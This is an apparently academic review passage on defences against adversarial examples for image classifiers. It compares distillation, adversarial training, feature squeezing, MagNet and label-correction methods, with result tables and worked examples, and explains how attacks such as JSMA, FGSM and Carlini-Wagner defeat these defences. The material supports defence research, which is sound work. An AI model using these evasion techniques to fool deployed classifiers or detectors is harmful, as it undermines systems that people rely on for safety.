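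## Tests of defences that try to restore the right label

Most defences that try to restore the right label change how the network learns. Defensive distillation seemed to stop JSMA almost completely, but it only hid the derivatives that JSMA relies on. Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, mainly for the kind and size of change used in training. There is little evidence so far that adding importance maps to training makes labels more accurate under attack.

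### How defensive distillation flattens the derivatives

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, added a setting called the temperature, T, to the softmax. Writing Z for logits and F for probabilities, the formula becomes

Fᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) / (e^(Z₁/T) + e^(Z₂/T) + …)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender uses it in four steps:

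1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify images.

If the logits stay the same, raising the temperature shrinks every entry in the Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues expected the network to remain less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed more formal analysis. They ran JSMA with its usual cap of 112 altered values, making 900 attempts at each temperature:

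| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. At a temperature of 100, the average derivative was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the defence to adapt to it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

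Distillation at a temperature of 1 gave almost no protection (second row of the table), so the benefit came from the temperature and not from the extra information in the probabilities.

### Why the weakness remained

A network trained at a temperature of 100 compensates by making its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the total size of the logits averaged 482 on the distilled network and 5.8 on an ordinary one. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the softmax turns these large logits into probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1.

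The three-pixel image from the first section shows the effect. Its logits are 3 for class A and 2.6 for class B, so the probability of A is 60%, and it falls at a rate of 0.72 as pixel 3 brightens. If both logits are 100 times larger, the probability of A differs from 1 by 4 · 10⁻¹⁸, and the rate is about 10⁻¹⁵. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the probability to exactly 1 and can compute the rate as zero.

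But the boundary between the classes is in the same place, so brightening pixel 3 by 0.14 still flips the label. An attacker can also recover the original derivatives by dividing the logits by 100.

Carlini and Wagner made this correction to JSMA. They divided the logits by the temperature, computed the derivatives of the resulting probabilities, and picked one pixel at a time by the score aᵢ − bᵢ. This score ranks pixels by the derivative of the target's probability, as JSMA's own score does when computed on probabilities.

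On MNIST, the corrected attack reached the target label in 96.4% of attempts against the distilled network, altering 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded in 86% of attempts against an ordinary network, altering 45 pixels. Distillation therefore provides no real protection. It doesn't necessarily make a network weaker, since Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

The result also casts doubt on Papernot and colleagues' original estimate that distillation raised the share of pixels an attacker must alter on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%. Their attack stopped at 14.3%, so the higher figure probably reflects failed searches more than the number of changes needed. The corrected attack altered less than 5% of pixels.

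In their longer paper from the same year, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell as before, but the average size of the changes found by their own L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). On CIFAR-10, distillation did raise the average L2 size of a targeted attack from 0.33 to 0.60, but even the larger figure corresponds to less than three of the 255 brightness levels per channel value.

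They also broke the defence without using its derivatives. They made adversarial digits that an ordinary network mislabelled with high confidence, then tried them on the distilled network. When that confidence was high enough, the distilled network mislabelled almost all of them too. This test is useful for any defence suspected of hiding its derivatives, because adversarial images made on another network don't require them.

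Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA on logits failed against distilled networks, but Wiyatno and Xu found that it nearly always worked. This may be partly because Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target for each image. Carlini and Wagner also could not explain why dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM work again. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks also get past distillation.

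### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training itself. For a network with weights θ, the defender tries to solve

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and δ is a perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice, the defender attacks each batch of images, usually with a few steps of PGD, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results.

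The formula covers only perturbations within the chosen budget, and the defender can only approximate the inner maximum. A network can therefore fail because the real attack uses a different budget, or because the training attack was too weak.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs on ImageNet with a limit of 2/255 per channel value, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at several limits. Here is the accuracy of two of them:

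| Largest change per value | ResNet-50 | ViT-Large/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60.6% | 72.4% |
| 1/255 | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| 2/255 (the training limit) | 31.5% | 36.6% |
| 3/255 | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| 5/255 | 8.2% | 6.7% |

Accuracy falls steadily, with no sudden drop at the training limit. At 5/255, none of the 36 networks labelled more than 12.8% of images correctly.

The most widely used comparison of such defences is RobustBench, a public benchmark that tests CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255. One of its 2019 networks labels 59.5% of attacked images correctly. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists 71.1% for a network from 2023, but the page covers only three networks, so the record may be higher. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, which makes the scores comparable, but an adaptive attack could lower them.

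### Why L-infinity training gives little protection against sparse attacks

With a limit of 8/255, an attacker can change every pixel value by about 3% of the brightness range. A sparse attacker can turn a black pixel white, a change about 32 times as large.

A model that resists small changes to every pixel can still be vulnerable to a large change in one pixel. Consider two linear models, one that relies on a single pixel with a weight of 10 and another that relies on 100 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each. If every pixel can change by 0.03, an attacker can shift either model's output by 0.3. If only one pixel can change, but by the full range of 1, the attacker can shift the first model's output by 10 and the second's by only 0.1. L-infinity training guards against the small changes, which affect both models equally, so it does not favour the model that spreads its weights.

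Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with attacks that could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Their own attack gives every pixel a score and changes the 20 pixels with the highest scores. It uses gradients to update both the scores and the new pixel values, and starts again with random scores if the selection gets stuck. They compared it with PGD₀, an older sparse attack, and with Sparse-RS, the random search that uses no derivatives. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly, with ranges where they tested several networks:

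| Training | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.6–92.4 | 21.4–29.3 | 9.0–9.9 | 6.1–8.5 | 5.3–6.7 |
| L2, 0.5 | 89.8–95.2 | 17.2–31.8 | 5.8–15.8 | 10.5–18.8 | 4.9–14.1 |
| L1, 12 | 76.2–80.7 | 37.1–39.8 | 17.9–18.1 | 24.6–25.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| PGD₀ | 77.5–90.0 | 56.0–61.1 | 9.9–27.3 | 2.9–4.9 | 2.4–4.5 |
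| Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

L-infinity training at the limit used by RobustBench leaves at most 6.7% of images with the right label. L1 training does better, probably because an L1 limit already allows an attacker to concentrate changes on a few pixels.

Training a network against a weak attack can leave it vulnerable to stronger ones. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced PGD₀ and used it to train networks against sparse changes. Networks trained this way label more than half of images correctly under PGD₀, but fewer than 5% under the combined attack. Their training used the right kind of budget, but they learned to withstand only one way of searching it.

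The networks trained on Sparse-PGD are much stronger, but the table shows that random search beats the white-box attack on them by a wide margin. A defender who tested the plain version with Sparse-PGD alone would report an accuracy of 75% instead of 36%. Zhong and Liu interpret this as gradient masking, as in distillation but less severe. They attribute it to the L0 budget, because an attacker who has to keep exactly 20 pixels often can't follow the gradient.

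Training on Sparse-PGD also worked on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, the trained network labelled 86.2% of clean images correctly, and 61.2% when the attacks could change 200 pixels. A network trained on PGD₀ labelled 1.8% correctly under the same attacks. On traffic signs with 600 altered pixels, the two training methods gave 85.4% and 0% respectively. Zhong and Liu used 500 images for each test, and none of the attacks was designed for their defence.

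Choosing the right pixels matters during training too. Training with Sparse-PGD is slow because it takes 20 steps per batch. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that a network trained with a single step learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. This happens mainly because one step picks poor pixel locations, not because it changes the pixels by the wrong amount.

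### Training with importance maps

In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined adversarial training with Grad-CAM maps. Their network minimises

label loss + 0.5 · attack loss + guide loss + mixing loss

The attack loss penalises differences in the probabilities and Grad-CAM maps between each clean image and a version altered by PGD. The guide loss pushes the map towards a guide map of the regions the network should use. The mixing loss uses blends of two images from the same class and favours maps that mark small areas.

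People usually have to draw guide maps by hand. To avoid that work, Chen and colleagues use a grey copy of the image, arguing that it shows the outlines of objects. But a grey copy has high values wherever the image is bright, so for a black dog on snow it would mark the snow rather than the dog.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs from four sources and on wildlife pictures from four camera locations. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a limit of 0.02. These are the percentages of attacked images labelled correctly:

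| Images | Ordinary training | Best of six other methods | Full method | Full method without the guide loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5 | 77.4 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| LabelMe | 4.2 | 7.3 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SUN09 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 52.2 | 55.2 |
| VOC2007 | 13.0 | 15.6 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| Camera location 38 | 9.8 | 41.9 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Camera location 43 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Camera location 46 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
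| Camera location 100 | 12.1 | 24.0 | 55.3 | 62.4 |

The full method beats all six rivals in every test. Most of its protection comes from training on attacked images, since removing the attack loss cut accuracy at the camera locations to between 4% and 36%. The guide loss does not explain the method's lead, because the network was at least as accurate under attack without it on six of the eight sets.

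Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary PGD training, and their version without the guide loss still seems to penalise changes in the Grad-CAM map. Their results therefore can't show whether importance maps helped. Hahnemann and colleagues did compare their method with ordinary PGD training, and found that adding maps made labels less accurate under attack.

Chen and colleagues argue that the guide loss is worthwhile because it improves the explanations. They measured how far the predicted probability falls when they remove the most important region (a larger fall is better) and when they keep only that region (a smaller fall is better). The guide loss improved the first measure on four of the eight sets and the second on only two, so this benefit is also uncertain.

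The researchers also tried FGSM, its momentum version and SCA, which uses a diffusion model to make more natural-looking changes. Their method kept its lead in most cases, but its accuracy fell sharply at larger limits. None of these attacks was adaptive, and the tests did not include AutoAttack. The PGD attack may also have been weak. The ordinary network still labelled 38.5% of the Caltech101 images correctly under that attack, whereas Reddy and Gujral's PGD attack succeeded on every image with the same nominal limit.

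### Cleaning an image according to its saliency

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation from the image without changing the network. *SAD* (Tran, Patrick and colleagues, 2020) does this with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation but also damages the object, so *SAD* compresses the background more than the object.

Their saliency maps do not come from the classifier. A separate network, PiCANet, predicts which parts of a picture stand out to people. The defence divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, averages the saliency in each block on a scale from 0 to 255, and picks a JPEG quality from a list:

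position in the list = saliency · (length of the list) / 255, rounded down

With the quality list (50, 70, 90), counted from position 0, a background block with a saliency of 30 gets 0.35, which rounds down to position 0, a quality of 50. A block on the object with a saliency of 200 gets 2.35, which rounds down to position 2, a quality of 90.

Tran and colleagues attacked VGG-16 with FGSM and DeepFool, without adapting the attacks to the defence. They then measured how well other saliency networks could still find the main object. On one set of 1,000 images, the correlation between one network's maps and maps drawn by people was 0.912 for clean images and 0.843 after FGSM. Uniform JPEG compression left it at 0.840, while saliency-based compression raised it to 0.862, recovering about a quarter of the loss. DeepFool hardly affected the maps, and cleaning the images it had altered made the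 maps slightly worse.

The experiment did not measure whether VGG-16 labelled the cleaned images correctly, which Tran and colleagues left for future work, so it is no evidence that the defence restores labels. The defence may also suit attackers who use importance scores, because they tend to put changes on the object, where it compresses least. An adaptive attacker could also alter the image so that PiCANet marks the attacked area as salient.

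### Robust networks make better substitutes for an attacker

Adversarial training can help attackers as well as defenders. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues built transfer attacks on four small network designs, each with ordinary and with adversarial training, and tried them on eight larger designs. They used MIG, the momentum attack guided by integrated gradients, with a limit of 16/255 and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average accuracy of the targets:

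| Substitute used for the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary network | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made with adversarially trained substitutes worked better against both groups, but the difference was far larger against targets that also had adversarial training. A defender who tested those targets only with attacks made with ordinary networks would greatly overestimate their robustness.

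Awad and colleagues explain the result with integrated gradients. For a picture of an ostrich, the map from an adversarially trained DenseNet highlighted the head, body and legs, while the map from the ordinary version highlighted feather texture and parts of the background. If robust networks all rely on the shape of the object, an attack that disrupts that shape in one of them should work on the others. This is close to the reasoning behind FIA.

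Ordinary substitutes produced stronger attacks than adversarially trained ones in 5 of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets, mostly when the two networks were closely related. For example, attacks from an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, compared with 22.9% for attacks from the adversarially trained version. These exceptions fit this account because related networks probably share even their less general features.

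The explanation still rests on comparing a few maps by eye. The main test also used only MIG, which might benefit more from clearer maps than other attacks would. The limit of 16/255 was eight times the 2/255 used in training. The robust targets were already close to failing under direct attacks at 5/255, and the experiment did not measure how well attacks transfer between robust networks within the training limit.

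## Experiments that measure both the flag and the label

A defence can correctly flag an image as attacked and still mislabel it, because the two tasks need different information. To flag the image, the defence needs only a trace of tampering, such as odd noise or a label that changes when the defender blurs the image. To label it correctly, the defence has to recover what the image showed before the attack, and the trace may not reveal that.

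Many defences don't try to recover the correct label. When a defender adds a detector to an existing classifier, the classifier still gives the same wrong label. An importance map doesn't fix this by itself, since it usually explains the label the classifier gave. If the network labels a dog "cat", the map shows which pixels support "cat". A detector can work even when every label is wrong. Chen and colleagues, who compare two networks' outputs for the same street scene, say that two weak networks could be acceptable as long as their outputs are inconsistent.

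### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a detector flags 90% of 1,000 attacked images, and the classifier labels 10% of them correctly. If the flag and the label are independent, the images divide as follows:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A system that rejects flagged images acts on a wrong label for 90 of the 1,000 images, an error rate of 9%, while one that must act on every label does so for 900, or 90%. Robust accuracy with detection would be 91%, although the system that rejects flagged images acts on a correct label for only ten.

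These rates are realistic, since Zhang and colleagues measured 95% and 6% in one test. The assumption that the flag and the label are independent is harder to justify. Without it, rates of 90% and 10% could leave anywhere from 0 to 100 unflagged images with a wrong label, so an experimenter has to count how many images have each combination of flag and label.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

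In the first section's example, one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean images. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 attacks and 4,995 clean images, so fewer than 2% of its flags are real attacks.

The harm from rejecting flagged images also depends on whether their labels are correct. If the classifier is right on 95% of the clean images that the detector flags, rejection discards about 4,745 correct labels. It also blocks about 250 ordinary mistakes and 81 wrong labels caused by attacks (90% of the 90 attacks the detector caught).

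### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used the same three simple image operations both to detect attacks and to correct labels. The first reduces the number of brightness levels. At one bit per pixel, every pixel darker than 0.5 becomes black and the rest become white. The second, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The third, non-local means, averages similar patches from a wider area.

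To correct the label, the classifier simply labels the squeezed image. To detect an attack, the defender compares the class probabilities before and after squeezing, adds up the absolute differences, and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. The total can range from 0 to 2. Here is an invented example for a digit that is really an 8:

| | "3" | "5" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before squeezing | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
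| Probability after squeezing | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The total difference is 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.60, which is strong evidence of an attack. But the label after squeezing is "5", which is still wrong.

Xu and colleagues ran JSMA with two kinds of target: the next class in order, so that a 3 should become a 4, and the class that the network considered least likely. The table gives the results for both, in that order:

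| Images and operation | Labelled correctly | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no squeezing | 27%, 40% | – |
| MNIST, one bit | 50%, 49% | 100%, 100% |
| MNIST, 2 × 2 median | 62%, 56% | 94%, 100% |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 82%, 79% | 97%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, no squeezing | 0%, 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, four bits | 23%, 20% | 4%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 84%, 76% | 84%, 88% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 44%, 32% | 24%, 27% |

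The label column covers all 100 images per attack, including those where JSMA failed, while the flag column covers only successful attacks in the half of the data reserved for testing.

Squeezing MNIST digits to one bit per pixel flagged every successful JSMA attack but left about half of all the images mislabelled. JSMA turns black pixels white, and they stay white at one bit. With the first target, 27 of the 100 images were labelled correctly before squeezing. If those labels stayed correct, squeezing corrected only 23 of the other 73.

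Flagging an image takes a much smaller change in the predicted probabilities than correcting its label. One-bit squeezing hardly affects the probabilities for clean digits, so the researchers could set the threshold at 0.0005. Moving 0.025 percentage points of probability from one class to another is enough to reach it. Against the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, one-bit squeezing corrected no labels but flagged 56% of the successful images.

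Median smoothing repairs more labels because it removes isolated white specks. In a 3 × 3 window, at least five of the nine pixels must be white for the output pixel to be white, so a clump of four specks disappears. The larger window also damages thin pen strokes, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.43% to 98.95%.

Squeezing CIFAR-10 photographs to four bits had the opposite result, with more correct labels than flags. This operation disturbs clean photographs more, so the threshold had to be much higher (0.79). JSMA also produced predictions with low confidence, averaging about 43% for the first target. If the wrong class has a probability of 0.43 and the right one 0.40, squeezing can correct the label by changing them to 0.38 and 0.45. These changes total only 0.10, far below the threshold for a flag.

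The best combination of operations flagged 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. The ImageNet tests do not include JSMA because it ran out of memory.

On MNIST, the same detector flagged only 20% of attacks that had failed to fool the classifier, so the flag and the label were far from independent. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 attacked images have the right label, the detector flags 883 of the 900 mislabelled images and 20 of the others, or 90% of the total. That is almost the same overall rate as in the first table, but 17 mislabelled images go unflagged instead of 90.

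Xu and colleagues advise against using squeezing alone to correct labels. An attacker could make an image that looks plain grey, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and one-bit squeezing would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The detector would catch this because the probabilities before and after squeezing would differ. However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger attack settings get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

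### MagNet

Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) combines detectors with a "reformer". Both use autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input, trained only on clean images. MagNet flags an image if an autoencoder's copy differs too much from it. On CIFAR-10, MagNet also flags an image if the classifier gives the image and its copy very different probabilities. If no detector flags an image, the reformer replaces it with an autoencoder's copy and the classifier labels the copy, so flagged images get no label.

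Meng and Chen count an attacked image as correct if MagNet either flags it or labels it correctly, so their published accuracy combines the two tasks. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 93.7% against the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and 77.5% against the L0 version. The 77.5% could mean that MagNet flagged that share of the images and labelled none of the rest correctly, or that it flagged none and labelled 77.5% correctly. For clean images, a flag counts as an error, and MagNet lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%.

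Xu and colleagues tested MagNet's detectors separately on their own collection of attacks. The detectors caught 96% of successful attacks on MNIST but only 50% on CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates of 0.4% and 1.3%.

Meng and Chen also varied how confident the attack made the network in the wrong label. The reformer worked best on low-confidence attacks, which make small changes, and the detectors worked best on high-confidence attacks, which make larger ones. Larger changes are easier to detect but destroy more of the evidence for the original class. MagNet was weakest at medium confidence, where the reformer and detectors were both less effective, though its combined accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80%.

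Another experiment measured only correct labels. The researchers removed the detectors, trained eight different reformers and attacked each one at the lowest confidence level. The classifier labelled more than 90% of images correctly when MagNet used a reformer other than the one under attack, but almost none when it used the same one. Choosing a reformer at random for each image gave an accuracy of about 81%, which is what one failure in eight would produce. The random choice therefore works only if the attacker doesn't build an image that fools all eight. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) and *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describe further attacks on MagNet.

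### An extra class for attacked images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They trained an ordinary network, attacked its training images, and then trained a second network on two clean images for every attacked one. The second network had an extra class for all attacked images. It assigns each image only one class, so it can flag an image or give it a digit label, but not both.

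Their results on MNIST separate correct labels, flags and errors:

| Attacks in training | Attack in the test | Right label | Flagged | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | FGSM, 0.2 | 0.2% | 99.78% | 0.02% |
| Same kind | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 0.02% | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| FGSM | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 0% | 9.63% | 90.37% |
| JSMA | FGSM, 0.1 | 2.04% | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| JSMA | FGSM, 0.4 | 0.22% | 98.45% | 1.33% |

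In the second row, a system that rejects flagged images makes an error on 16% of JSMA images. A system that needs the correct digit gets it for only two images in 10,000. The network could give its second choice for a flagged image, but Grosse and colleagues did not measure how often that choice would be correct.

Training on JSMA helped the network flag FGSM images, but training on FGSM hardly helped it flag JSMA images. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that JSMA images may lie between the ordinary classes, while FGSM images may lie in a quite separate region.

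The network labelled many more images correctly in a transfer attack. When the attacker used an ordinary network to build FGSM images with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the defended network labelled 43% correctly and flagged 56%. At a limit of 0.275, it flagged all of them. As with MagNet, larger changes led to more flags and fewer correct labels.

The extra class reduced accuracy on clean digits only slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network flagged about 0.5% of these digits. But *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, points out that the tests used small models with few classes, and that the defender needs examples of an attack before training. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack also defeated this defence every time.

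Other versions of the extra class have the same limited aim. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) proposes a "null" label for discarding attacked images instead of recovering their original labels. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) describes networks that learn the null class from shuffled or mixed-up digits, so training requires no attacked images. It ends by suggesting that this be combined with adversarial training, so that the network labels attacked images that are still recognisable and gives the null label to meaningless ones.

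### Correcting flagged images with importance maps

Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, tried to recover the right label after a detector has flagged the image. They assumed that the detector makes no mistakes. They computed an importance map for the wrong label and weakened the pixels that support it, having noticed that these pixels usually lie outside the area that supports the right label in the original image.

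In the simpler version, they used Grad-CAM to find the region that supports the wrong label, then deleted or blurred some of its pixels at random. The other version uses iGOS, a method that searches for a mask M that lowers the wrong class's score when applied as follows:

corrected image = M · attacked image + (1 − M) · blurred image

The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. If an attacked pixel has a brightness of 0.9, its blurred copy has a brightness of 0.3 and M is 0.25, the corrected brightness is 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.45. The search must stop early enough to leave the real object intact, so Kao and colleagues limited how far the wrong class's probability could fall.

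They tested seven white-box attacks, including versions of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner but not JSMA. The table shows the lowest and highest share of labels that each method corrected across these attacks. Mini-ImageNet here is a set of 15 ImageNet classes.

| Correction | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the whole image | 39–62% | 22–32% | 11–32% |
| JPEG compression | 0–13% | 0–40% | 26–87% |
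| Autoencoder | 50–76% | 29–73% | 64–71% |
| Blur the Grad-CAM region | 25–40% | 22–57% | 33–75% |
| iGOS | 85–97% | 47–87% | 50–87% |
| iGOS after JPEG compression | 88–97% | 42–94% | 73–98% |

An importance map doesn't guarantee a good correction. The Grad-CAM version was often no better than simple alternatives, and on MNIST it did worse than blurring the whole image. Kao and colleagues say that each image needed different settings, and that Grad-CAM often gave wrong explanations on CIFAR-10.

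iGOS did much better, but on Mini-ImageNet some of the credit belongs to JPEG compression. Without it, iGOS corrected 50% of FGSM images with an L-infinity limit, fewer than the autoencoder's 64%. With compression it corrected 73%. FGSM was also the hardest attack to correct on CIFAR-10, where the combined method repaired only 42% of images with an L2 limit and 51% with an L-infinity limit.

### Attacking the attacked image

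The iGOS correction is itself a kind of attack on the wrong label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, January 2026) takes this idea further and drops the importance map. The method runs an ordinary attack, such as FGSM, on the flagged image until the label changes, then uses the new label as its estimate of the original one.

The three-pixel image from the first section shows why this can work. The attacker changed (1, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0.4, 0.1), which lowered class A's score from 3 to 2.5, just under class B's 2.6. The defender doesn't know the original image, but can compute which changes weaken B's lead. FGSM brightens pixel 2 and darkens pixel 3. After a step of 0.02, the image is (1, 0.42, 0.08) and A's score is back to 2.6, so any larger step restores the label. The correction needs to be just over a fifth of the original change because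 the attack stopped close to the boundary.

If there are only two classes, a second attack that changes a misclassified image's label always corrects it. If there are ten, the attack could move the image into another wrong class, so success depends on the original class being the nearest one in the direction of the second attack.

Morimoto and colleagues first tested attacks that accept any wrong label, using 1,000 successful attacks for each combination of method and image collection. The correction was right at least 91% of the time across seven attacks, including two black-box ones, and at least 98.7% of the time for JSMA. On CIFAR-10, JSMA's changes had an average L2 size of 0.72, while the FGSM correction's was only 0.008. The correction only had to move the image across the boundary, which it did without reversing JSMA's changes, since its direction was almost at right angles to the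 reverse of the attack.

The method was less reliable when the attacker chose a label that the network considered unlikely. These are the correction rates when the attacker aimed for the network's second or fifth choice:

| Attack | MNIST, second | MNIST, fifth | CIFAR-10, second | CIFAR-10, fifth | ImageNet, second | ImageNet, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.0% | 17.2% | 95.7% | 12.2% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
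| JSMA | 98.8% | 87.0% | 99.3% | 76.7% | 99.7% | 85.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.3% | 94.8% | 99.7% | 87.7% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| HopSkipJump (sees only labels) | 99.4% | 92.8% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 72.8% | 51.7% |

When the attacker aims for the fifth choice, other classes may lie between the attacked image and its original class, and the correction can stop in one of them. FGSM moves in a straight line and can end far beyond the boundary. On CIFAR-10, its changes for the fifth choice had an average L2 size of 9.2, equivalent to changing every value by about 42 of the 255 brightness levels, much more than the usual limit of 8. The worst results therefore provide little evidence about subtle attacks.

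A more serious limitation is that the correction relies on attacks stopping near the boundary. An attacker who knew this could aim for high confidence instead, as in the MagNet experiments. Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat their correction.

### Detection and correction together

Morimoto and colleagues also combined their method with a real detector, A²D, which attacks every input and flags those whose labels change too easily. All the attacked images had wrong labels at the start, so the results for CIFAR-10 fall into three groups. Here A²D used BIM for its test attacks, and FGSM made the corrections:

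| Attack | Flagged and corrected | Flagged, still wrong | Not flagged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.2% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| BIM | 98.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| JSMA | 93.6% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

After correction, almost all of the flagged JSMA images had the right label, but more than a fifth of the flagged FGSM images were still mislabelled.

These corrections lower accuracy on clean images. The detector wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean images, and the final accuracy on clean images was 86.6%, exactly the share it let through. This is because the method keeps changing a flagged image until its label changes, so a flagged image that was labelled correctly ends up with a wrong label.

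If one input in 1,000 were an attack, then in every 100,000 inputs the system would correct at most 100 labels and make more than 13,000 correct labels wrong. Even if every attack were JSMA, attacks would have to make up about one input in eight before the system corrected more labels than it made wrong. The detector's false-positive rate therefore matters more than the correction rate in most ordinary uses.

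### When a system can afford to reject an image

Rejecting an input is acceptable if the system can do something safe without a label. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drone that returns to base when it detects an attack. A phone that rejects a face can ask for a password, and a hospital can send a flagged scan to a radiologist if there is time.

An online service can also use flags to identify malicious customers. Xu and colleagues argue that flagging even failed attacks is valuable, because attackers may need many attempts. But blocking a customer after one flag would be unfair, because with a false-positive rate of 5% and independent errors, an honest customer who sends 20 images has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

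Rejecting flagged images is much riskier for a self-driving car. Morimoto and colleagues point out that a car that ignores a flagged stop sign will drive past it. Stopping at every flagged sign isn't safe either, because one might be a speed limit sign on a fast road. Kao and colleagues add that a car can't wait for a person to check the image.

In such cases, an attacker can use rejection to cause a denial of service, making the system unusable without controlling its output. The attacker only needs to trigger a flag, which is easier when the detector is more sensitive. Large changes are often the easiest to flag. Grosse and colleagues' network, for example, flagged every FGSM image with a limit above 0.5.

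Correcting flagged images avoids the interruption of rejecting them, but the system then acts on more wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 test with FGSM, it would act on a wrong label for 18.8% of attacked images if it rejected the flagged ones, and for 36.8% if it corrected them. Correction would also give it the right label for the other 63.2%. If rejection itself does no harm, correcting these images is worthwhile only when a wrong label does less than about 3.5 times as much harm as a right label does good.

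## What theory says about detecting and classifying

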